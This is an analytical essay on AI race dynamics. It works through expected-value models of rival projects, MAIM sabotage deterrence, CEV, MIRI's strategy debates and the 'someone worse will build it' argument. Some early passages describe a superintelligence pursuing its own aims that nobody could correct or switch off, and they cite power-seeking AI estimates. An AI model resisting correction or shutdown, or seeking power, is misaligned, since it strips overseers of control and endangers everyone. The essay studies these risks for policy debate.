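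Their case depends on one state's choice affecting the other's, which the table leaves out. Like Rendall and colleagues, they think China isn't racing yet but might start if America did. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that China would hold back if America raced. Racing is then worth 1.2 to America, and holding back is worth more if it raises that chance above 40 percent. Nobody has measured how strongly China would respond. A supporter of racing might say that any government that believed in a decisive advantage would see American restraint as an opportunity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would answer that America can also change China's choice through agreements and threats, which carry smaller risks than a race.

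### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers for a state that races: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI it builds.

A war could start in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear power that is falling behind might let an AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two countries might both expect to win. Even a mistaken fear that a rival's AI could destroy a country's nuclear weapons might make its leaders quicker to use them.

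If the first state to build a superintelligence loses control of it, no state wins. A decisive advantage is useful to a government only if the AI does what the government wants. An AI that pursued other aims, and that nobody could correct or switch off, would have power over the state that built it as well as over that state's enemies. It could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

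They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But an AI could seek power without getting much of it, so this figure is not an estimate of how likely people are to lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think people would probably lose control if they let AI systems design their successors at full speed with today's safeguards.

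Aschenbrenner treats the danger as a reason to race, because a country with a "healthy lead" can use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment and can negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take over America. The government would have to care enough about safety to slow down when it mattered, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

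The idea of using a lead to slow down is sound, and Anthropic's recent training delay is a small example. But the race that produces the lead may also make people less willing to use it that way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

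### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals may not wait to find out whether the leader can keep control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state came close to superintelligence, the others would feel threatened, because they could end up at that state's mercy if it kept control and everyone could die if it didn't. The other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would have little reason to begin.

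Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because they expect devastating retaliation. The threats range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They think attacking a project is much easier than protecting it. A data centre deep underground, for example, might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could interfere in the meantime.

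They want governments to explain in advance what would provoke each kind of response, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Inspections would help states distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from ordinary AI services. Building data centres in remote places would keep cities out of danger. They see the resulting stalemate as temporary, and hope that states will use it to agree on ways of checking each other's work.

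Deterrence works only if the threat is believable, and Rendall and colleagues question whether it would be. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, and they may be unwilling to risk war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. However, the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion might alarm leaders just as much.

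Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better security at AI companies could stop covert sabotage and cyberattacks from working, leaving only missiles. One side might then fire them because it has misjudged what is happening inside a data centre. They also expect better algorithms and chips to reduce the need for huge data centres, which would leave rivals without an obvious target. They therefore think MAIM could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently, and can't say whether it would carry a higher or lower risk of nuclear war than a race.

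A fast takeoff would also leave rivals little time to react. They could investigate, negotiate and act during a five-year takeoff, but in a three-month takeoff they would have to discover it, agree on what it meant and respond within weeks. They might do better to strike before the takeoff began, but they would then have the least evidence that it was coming.

### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. It argues that anyone who believes these assumptions should not want to race, but it doesn't argue that they are true.

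If both are true, America's rivals will see an American project as a threat to their existence. They will try to steal its results, which would let them keep up. If America's security prevents this, they will have more reason to attack. America could avoid this dilemma if its rivals didn't realise what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but one that size would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but in such a close race nobody could spare time for safety.

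Katzke and Futerman think a project that survived all this would face the greatest danger of losing control of its AI, because only a very rapid rise in capability would give it a decisive advantage. Rivals could see a gradual rise coming and either interfere or keep up. If America did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

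They conclude that the two countries are playing what they call a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

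This conclusion depends on the numbers. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 11 to 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where racing looks rational. In it, America sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

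Tan's finding that a larger danger may not deter anyone applies only to a race already under way. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the benefit of being first. That model describes states that haven't started racing, so it fits the present better than Tan's if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that America and China have not begun a race to AGI.

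The objections in *The Manhattan Trap* also don't apply to a government that wants better AI than China's for its economy and armed forces but doesn't expect to dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman accept that such a government has no need to race to superintelligence. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more generally that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

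### When several projects arrive close together

The first AGI may not give anyone a decisive advantage. On one view, AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects that trade with and steal from each other. Several would be almost as strong as the leader, and coalitions could hold it back. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues against this view, but in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew one of his key arguments as seriously flawed and offered an improved version.

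A Lowy Institute article questions the word "race" because it suggests a finish line and a decisive advantage for whoever crosses it first. Coming second is much less frightening if the leader gains no such advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the other countries could resist the leader together and might catch up later.

If projects A, B and C all launch within a few months of each other, people have to live with all three systems. The slower projects then matter as much as the first, unlike in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If each system has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 27 percent, and A can reduce only its own share of that risk.

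## How should an argument for one project change when a rival may win?

The earlier expected-value example with projects A, B and C included only A's chance of winning and the quality of A's own system. A more general formula also includes the effect A's actions can have on how well things go if B or C wins.

Let p_i be the chance that project i is first, and let v_i be the value of the outcome if it is, on a scale from 0 for a disaster to 1 for the best realistic result. One of the cases should be that nobody builds the AI in the period under discussion. The probabilities then add up to 1, and the total expected value is

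V = Σ p_i v_i

An action that makes small differences to these numbers changes the total by about

ΔV = Σ v_i Δp_i + Σ p_i Δv_i

The Δp sum covers changes in who wins, and the Δv sum covers changes in how well things go after someone wins. As before, a gain in A's chances is worth only the difference between A's value and the value of whatever A displaces.

Suppose project A has a 0.2 chance of winning, and its win would be worth 0.8. Its rivals share the remaining 0.8 chance, and their wins would be worth 0.6 on average. The expected value is then (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64.

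| What happens | Calculation | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| A takes two percentage points of winning chance from its rivals | 0.02 × (0.8 − 0.6) | +0.004 |
| Only A adopts a safety technique worth 0.02 to its user | 0.2 × 0.02 | +0.004 |
| Every project adopts the technique | 1 × 0.02 | +0.02 |
| Every project hurries, which makes each system worse by 0.01 | 1 × (−0.01) | −0.01 |

Getting every project to use the technique is worth five times as much as raising A's chance of winning by two percentage points. If A gains those two points by starting a rush that makes every system slightly worse, the total falls by 0.006.

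The value of winning is also the hardest of these figures to estimate, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers. If A's supporters have overrated their own project by 0.1 and underrated its rivals by 0.1, the difference disappears and the two points are worth nothing, while the shared technique is still worth 0.02.

If keeping the technique secret brought A the two extra points, those points and A's own use of the technique would together be worth 0.008. Publishing is better once rivals with a combined 20 percent chance of winning adopt the technique, though they may refuse if its alignment tax is high. A commenter under *What I Think, If Not Why* compared a secret theory of Friendly AI to the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which does no good because nobody knows about it. The commenter made an exception if Yudkowsky was supremely confident of building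 the AI first. With the numbers above, a technique that only A uses has a fifth of the value it could have.

The example leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the AI in this period. Suppose A's two points come from that possibility instead of from its rivals. A delay would have some value because people would have longer to prepare. If that value is 0.7, A's gain shrinks to 0.002. If it is 0.9, A does harm by speeding up, even though its system is better than anyone else's.

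### How much does the winner matter?

A's advantage of 0.2 could have two quite different causes. Perhaps A's system has an 80 percent chance of working safely and its rivals' systems have only 60 percent, while any safe system would be worth 1. Or perhaps every system has an 80 percent chance of working, but a safe system in a rival's hands would be worth only 0.75 because the rival has worse aims. (In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that would be an enmity of 0.25.)

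If project A is safer than its rival, A can remove that difference by sharing its safety methods, and it then matters less who wins. Better methods don't fix a difference in aims, so A's supporters would have to win, make a deal with the rival or persuade it to change its aims.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that differences in aims would matter less than people expect if AI brought about a singularity, a change so great that it's hard to imagine life afterwards. Many people fear that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would use a superintelligence to put people in camps. The essay answers that he put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with that much power. This reasoning applies only to cruelty that helps a ruler stay in power. A superintelligence would make it easier for a ruler to impose a religion or punish old enemies,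 if he wanted to.

According to *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a race would be pointless if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. That is true if the two governments are equally careful, but if one is more likely to lose control of its system, people in both countries have a reason to want the other to win.

Who wins also matters little when safety is very easy or very hard for everyone. If A's system has a 5 percent chance of being safe and its rivals' systems have a 4 percent chance, raising A's chance of winning by two percentage points raises the chance of a safe AI by only 0.02 percentage points. In that case, almost any way of delaying the AI would do more good than helping A.

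### Coherent extrapolated volition and its rivals

One of Yudkowsky's stated goals for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic, his term for the procedure that would initially set an AI's aims. He wanted the programmers to supply only this procedure, which would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could then replace the procedure with something else.

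When people asked him, "What if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?", he answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. Well-meaning university researchers would fill it with something equally useless, such as tiny smiley faces, and they were far more likely to finish first. On this view, a builder who can't control the AI has a v close to 0, whatever the builder wanted, so the most dangerous careless project is the one most likely to win.

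Yudkowsky then imagined terrorists who were brilliant and cautious enough to solve the technical problem, and afraid that a mistake of their own would ruin the future of Islam. Looking for safeguards, they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They need advice that each side would accept from the other. Yudkowsky thought they would tell the programmer to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would want if he were wiser, and include the whole world in the calculation, which is the advice Yudkowsky took himself.

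If he is right, careful builders with opposed values would choose similar designs. A win by any of them would have nearly the same value, so they would gain almost nothing by racing each other.

But the terrorists in his story accept the plan partly because they expect the rest of humanity to embrace Islam after enough thought. They even ask for an extrapolation that goes far enough for this to happen. An atheist who accepts the same plan presumably expects a different outcome. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. They could agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence, and would find it easier to agree before the AI had answered.

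Small differences between two careful designs could also matter enormously, for example if only one project had noticed a serious flaw. One way to combine people's conflicting wishes is to have them negotiate, with the rule that a random person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw in this. Suppose one person in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everybody else, and the hell would be 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. If a good outcome is worth 1, everybody else values the lottery at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would give up almost anything to avoid it, so the one percent could dictate the result. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who might miss this flaw, potentially including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV reliably.

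In the comments under *What I Think, If Not Why*, the economist Robin Hanson also objected that somebody chose the procedure, however abstract it is, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that a person who volunteers to split a pie fairly isn't on the same moral level as one who seizes all of it. This defends the design, but Hanson was talking about how other people would react. A foreign government can't easily check whether a secret project's code treats its citizens fairly, so it might attack a fair project for the same reasons as an unfair one.

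In 2004 Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether two careful projects would have anything to fight over. He knew of only a handful of projects that might dabble in AI, and doubted that more than one had the necessary moral caution. Winning matters much more if rivals lack that caution. If every rival's win is worth 0 and A's is worth 0.8, raising A's chance of winning by two percentage points is worth 0.016, four times as much as in the first example. The case for helping his institute to win therefore depended heavily on the institute's low opinion of other projects.

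### The odds of a plan with many steps

The 2004 essay opens with a supposition that includes six steps besides winning the race: getting the funding, finding the people, putting the project together, solving the technical problems, teaching the AI and setting it running. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all six is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. If the institute also has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the overall chance is about 9 percent. That falls to 7 percent if there is an 80 percent chance that CEV is a good thing to ask of the AI.

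These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes the steps are independent, which they probably aren't. A team that is good enough to attract money will also find it easier to hire people and solve problems. Suppose the team is equally likely to be excellent, with a 95 percent chance of success at each step, or mediocre, with a 65 percent chance. Each step still has an 80 percent chance on average, but the chance of completing all six rises to 41 percent. Including the race lowers that to about 14 percent.

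Other connections lower the total. A project that solves the technical problems carefully may well be late, because careful work takes time. If its chance of being first is then only one in ten, the total falls from 9 percent to 2.6 percent.

The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. A critic could split the six steps into 12, carelessly leave each at 80 percent, and lower the overall probability from 26 percent to 7 percent before accounting for the race.

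The 9 percent is the chance that the whole plan works, not the value of supporting it. A donor who raises one step's chance of success from 80 to 90 percent adds about one percentage point to the plan's chance, and that could still be a bargain. But in the other 91 percent of cases, a rival builds the AI, nobody does, or the institute finishes first and gets it wrong. A donor should also ask what the same money would achieve in those cases.

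### Karnofsky's objection

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He objected that its scenario combined more specific claims than people realised. He saw a chance of over 90 percent that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Specialised AI tools might first change the world so much that earlier theories became useless, and some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. Or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same job, as he thought they had with Apple's assistant, Siri.

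These doubts reduce the theory's value to every possible winner. Karnofsky also thought that if the institute itself won, switching on its AI would be more than 90 percent likely to end about as badly as an unfriendly AI, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its argument for safety. On the scale used here, a win for the institute would then be worth at most about 0.1. He thought ordinary software development was safer. If so, making the institute more likely to win would do harm.

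The institute could also pass its theory on to other developers, but Karnofsky doubted that the most dangerous ones would use it. A programmer who rushes out an AI agent to beat other teams is already ignoring the usual advice to be careful and test, and is unlikely to adopt a difficult theory that would slow the project down. Karnofsky thought security measures to stop such people would be more useful. A technique worth 0.02 would be worth only 0.01 if reckless builders, whose systems may need it most, ignored it and had half the total chance of winning.

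Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the mission depended on far fewer specific claims than it seemed to. He reduced the case to four claims: machines will eventually do most tasks, they won't necessarily do what people like, people can improve the odds, and they should start now. He wanted to employ experts who could work out from the mathematics of a proposed AI how it would affect the things people value. Such experts would be useful whether the AI was a tool or an agent, and whether takeoff was slow or fast.

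This is a good defence of research on AI risk. It gives less support to the original plan, because all four claims could be true even if the institute had no chance of being first. They also don't show that this particular charity should get the money. Muehlhauser had separate arguments for that, such as its freedom to do things that a university research group couldn't.

He also argued that rivals make it unsafe to rely on tool AI. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. But a seventh team could also build an unfriendly AI even if the other six built Friendly ones, unless one of the Friendly systems was powerful enough to stop it. The original plan therefore needed something close to a decisive strategic advantage as well as a good design.

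### From building the AI to helping whoever builds it

The institute, by then called MIRI, continued the argument with Karnofsky in October 2013. In the published transcript (MIRI, 2014), Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly plan to build its own Friendly AI or do research for everyone to use. Yudkowsky said that the AI didn't have to come from "MIRI's basement", but it would have to come from a project that had, from the start, cared far more about safety than any existing one. He had never had much hope of showing some random project that was about to destroy the world how to make its AI safe. He thought a Friendly AI might reuse parts of an ordinary system, but that probably nobody could fit a Friendly design onto a finished one.

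Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, saw a sliding scale, where more safety research in advance would let developers add safety later. He and Yudkowsky were in effect disagreeing about Δv for rivals. If Yudkowsky is right, research helps only the few projects willing to build around it, and who wins matters a great deal, whereas if Steinhardt is right, the same research can help almost any winner.

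The value of research for rivals also depends on whether they will listen. In MIRI's (2014) summary of the conversation, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei argued that it is relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, now heads Anthropic and has direct influence over one possible winner, but that doesn't settle whether the others will listen.

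By 2017, MIRI was describing the kind of project that needed to win without saying which one it would be. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-term future. It reasoned that people would need a long, stable period to decide what they wanted, so somebody would first have to end the immediate danger from AI. The most likely way was for a project to build a limited AGI, with only the abilities needed for that job, and use it to develop protective technology. The project would need a long enough technical lead to spend substantial time on safety, tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good, among other things. MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions.

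*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that most of the list describes what humanity probably needs to do, though some readers took all of it for MIRI's plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop." MIRI's own part was to look for approaches to AGI that would be easier to make safe and to share what it learned with leading developers.

The 2017 list is still a long chain of conditions. MIRI chose it by assuming a good outcome and asking how it most likely came about. Even the most likely route to a good outcome can be unlikely. If good outcomes have a 10 percent chance and this route accounts for 60 percent of them, the route has a 6 percent chance. MIRI accepted that other routes deserved some resources too.

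CEV also became less dependent on one project. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky had already set it aside as too difficult to work on at that stage. The Arbital page recommends it only for a second AI, after a first has done a limited task that ends the immediate danger. People can agree now on CEV as a goal for that later system, whoever builds it. Its supporters then don't have to build the AI themselves, but they must rely on strangers to keep a promise. The page suggests setting up commitments or checks and balances in advance so that the later builders keep to the plan.

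*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives worldwide coordination to prevent the creation of powerful AGIs as its leading answer. This would make every project, even the most careful one, less likely to build the AI. The plan makes sense if a win by any current project would be worth very little. It doesn't require predicting the winner, but it works only if every project capable of winning complies.

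People still argue about whether the institute's early ambition to build the AI itself sped up the race. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* cites an article which says that Yudkowsky introduced Shane Legg to the idea of AGI in a talk in 2000, and later helped DeepMind's founders meet the investor Peter Thiel. A reply there says that Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions without trying to build anything, and that the attempt itself probably didn't speed up the race much. That may be right, but the institute's total effect includes the introductions too. If they made every project hurry, and hurrying made each project's outcome worse by 0.01, a two-point gain in the chance of winning could not make up for the harm. If they also made DeepMind's founders more careful, that counts too.

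### The principles that companies give their models

AI companies make a similar bet when they write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. If one of these companies builds the first superintelligence and its training works, its principles could affect everyone, but if another company wins, those principles have no direct effect on the winning system.

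Suppose a company has a 25 percent chance of being first, the bottom of the range estimated earlier for the leading one. If its principles make its own win better by 0.05, they add 0.0125 to the total. The principles may also make its models refuse some profitable work, which lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point. If its win is worth 0.2 more than a rival's, that reduces the total by only 0.002. A company in that position can adopt fairly strict principles and still raise the total.

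Imitation could nearly double the benefit. Suppose rivals with a combined 40 percent chance of winning copy the text of the principles but not the training methods that make a model follow it, so they gain only 0.03. This adds another 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012.

Rivals have the most reason to copy rules that customers like, such as, perhaps, a rule that the model should admit when it's unsure. They have much less reason to copy a rule against helping anyone, including the model's own developer, seize power, because customers will almost never see that rule in use. But it could be the most important rule after somebody has won.

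A rival that collects a model's answers for distillation may also copy some of that model's habits by accident. But a rival that collects mostly code will pick up few of those habits, and its later training could remove them.

Companies already use the principles to shape models that people rely on every day, and for that purpose the number of users matters more than the chance of being first. If several companies' systems coexist, each company's share of the influence replaces p. A company's pledge to share its future profits needs a similar discount, because it doesn't bind the company's rivals.

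### Which claims survive the presence of rivals

An argument for one project usually contains several kinds of claim, and rivals affect them differently. Here are four from the case for CEV and the institute.

| Claim | What happens to it when others may win |
|---|---|
| An AI trained to make people smile may fill the solar system with smiley faces | It applies to every builder who uses that method |
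| If an AI followed CEV, humanity could correct its programmers' moral mistakes | It is as true or false as before, but matters in proportion to the chance that somebody builds such an AI |
| Research can show how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself | Its value depends on the combined chance of the projects that would use it |
| Supporting the institute will give humanity a good future | Its value depends on how much the support raises the institute's chance of winning, and on how much better its win would be than the alternative |

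More rivals can make a warning about a disastrous method more important. If seven teams each have an independent 10 percent chance of trying the method, the chance that at least one does is 52 percent. But a promise about what one team will do with its AI becomes less important as rivals are added, because that team is less likely to be the one that builds it.

Detailed forecasts of what a particular AI would decide should be discounted most heavily, because they are useful only if the right project wins, its design works and the forecast is correct. In 2004 Yudkowsky was already tired of people arguing about what CEV would choose before anybody knew how to build it. He banned the subject from his mailing list for anyone who hadn't donated to the institute, but still let non-donors point out problems with the design.

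## Is "if we do not build it, someone worse will" a good argument?

Rivals usually weaken the case for supporting one project, yet people who start AI companies often give rivals as their main reason for starting. They argue that abstaining changes nothing, or makes things worse, because someone else will build the AI anyway. This replacement argument has four premises.

1. Someone will build the AI whether or not the speaker does.
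2. That builder would do worse.
3. The speaker's joining doesn't speed up the race or make it more dangerous.
4. The speaker judges its own merits correctly.

### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would probably happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. OpenAI opened that December. The email became public through a later lawsuit between the two men and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

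Altman gave no reason in his message to think that Google would do worse. Musk gave one in February 2016, when he wrote that a win for DeepMind, which Google owned, would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Neither man discussed in these messages whether a second well-funded laboratory would make Google hurry.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, reasons similarly. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, calls the company's work a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave that position to others. It also thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

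Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a reason to build large models that doesn't depend on someone worse building them otherwise. The most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of the danger, and Anthropic expects that this will require large models.

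The argument that someone worse will build AI is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models. It's a weaker reason for them to run a company that builds and sells those models, because they could study someone else's. Anthropic itself now gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But a careless company could refuse them access or ignore what they found.

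Anthropic has since used the replacement argument to loosen a promise. Its earlier safety policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who once argued against funding Yudkowsky's institute and now works at Anthropic, advocated for the change.

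The national version of the argument replaces Google with China. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he considers this rivalry harder to manage than the one between American companies because no single law binds both America and China. One law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions.

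### George and the bean bandits

Philosophers were discussing the argument decades before these companies existed. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

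A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their consequences, should tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he also objected to how obvious utilitarianism made it look. Without disputing the colleague's forecast, he argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. He called it an attack on George's integrity to require him to drop his deepest commitments whenever another person's plans changed the calculation, because his actions would then no longer come from his own convictions.

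Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting the other one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not simply because fewer people would die.

Two years later, Glover (1975) examined the wider family of excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He noted that the argument is very hard to challenge for anyone who thinks only consequences matter. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. At first, each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate, so the villagers still go hungry even though no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any of them.

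Glover answered with the principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) lists among his paper's key points. If 100 people together cause a harm that comes in degrees, each is responsible for a hundredth of it, even if nobody could notice that hundredth. He distinguished such harms from cases with an absolute threshold, such as an election, where one more vote changes nothing unless it decides the result. Speeding up an AI race is mostly a harm of the first kind, like stealing beans. A researcher who brings a dangerous system forward by an hour does a small harm, and thousands of researchers together may bring it forward by months.

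The principle doesn't answer George's colleague, though. If another bandit is waiting to take the bean that this one leaves, the villager loses it either way. For such cases Glover looked for less obvious effects. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains one of these, the spiral, where an action that seems to make no difference does make some. For instance, a refusal may encourage other people to refuse and make it easier to defy the powerful. Glover discussed Williams's view under the heading "The Solzhenitsyn principle", after the writer's idea that a person can let a lie rule the world but refuse to take part in it. Glover was reluctant to approve of such a refusal when it made the outcome worse.

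Williams's view therefore implies that a researcher can reasonably refuse a job at a leading AI company even if the person hired instead would be worse. Glover's view, by contrast, requires the researcher to ask whether someone else would certainly take the job and what else refusing would change.

### A new company is not a vacancy

George would fill an existing post, so the laboratory has one chemist whether or not he takes it. A researcher who joins an established AI company may be in roughly this position, but a person who founds a new company adds a competitor, because the existing ones stay in the race.

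Suppose two projects are equally likely to finish first, and each has a 70 percent chance of building a safe system. A newcomer with an 85 percent chance of building a safe system enters, and each project now has a one-in-three chance of winning. If the original two don't change what they do, the overall chance of a safe result rises from 70 to 75 percent. But if the extra competition makes all three projects five percentage points less safe, the gain disappears. In general, if a newcomer has probability p of winning and its system would be safer than its rivals' by d, its entry helps only if p × d is larger than the loss of safety it causes.

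That loss can be large. In the no-information version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team would cut each team's safety from 70 percent to about 47 percent. Making one of the three teams 15 points safer could not make up for that. Real companies may react much less to a new competitor, especially if it also teaches them something about safety.

The early history of OpenAI suggests that rivals do react. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, on the day OpenAI opened, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the staff, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency". The emails show that the two labs competed for researchers, but they don't show that DeepMind did less safety work as a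 result. Still, higher pay probably draws more talented people into a field, and they probably make it move faster.

### When every rival makes the same forecast

Suppose five companies would each prefer that nobody build the AI yet, but would rather build it themselves than let another company do so. Each one builds if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that somebody else will. If all five put that chance at 60 percent, they all build, and if they all put it at 40 percent, nobody does. Either forecast comes true, so the companies can point to the outcome as proof that they judged the situation well.

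Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this objection to the national version of the argument. A country that races may persuade its rival that racing is the only way to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is impossible. They leave open whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race no matter what, because they don't think any such opponent exists.

The objection fails if at least one capable builder would go ahead regardless. Google was already working on AI when OpenAI was founded in 2015. But the forecast made by OpenAI's founders may still have affected how many companies joined the race and how soon it started. Anthropic later broke away from OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI in 2023, so each company had more rivals to worry about.

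Altman's email also moves quickly from whether AI will ever arrive to who should build it first. Even if somebody is bound to build it eventually, a company that stays out might delay it by a year, and people could use that year to prepare. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Governments may not change the result even though they could, but a company that treats it as fixed has less reason to ask them to try.

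### When the most optimistic builder decides

A project can go ahead even if most of the people who could start it think it's a bad idea. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides separately whether the action would do more good than harm. The person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimated the benefits.

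Suppose building a certain AI would be harmful, with a value of −1. Five well-meaning and equally competent companies each estimate this value, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each company builds the AI if its estimate is above zero. Any one company has only a 16 percent chance of overestimating the value enough to build, but there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of the five will. With ten companies, the chance is 82 percent.

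The result depends on how many companies have to agree before anyone can build the AI. The table also shows the result if the AI's benefit would be +1.

| Who has to approve | Harmful AI goes ahead | Beneficial AI goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | under 0.1% | 42% |

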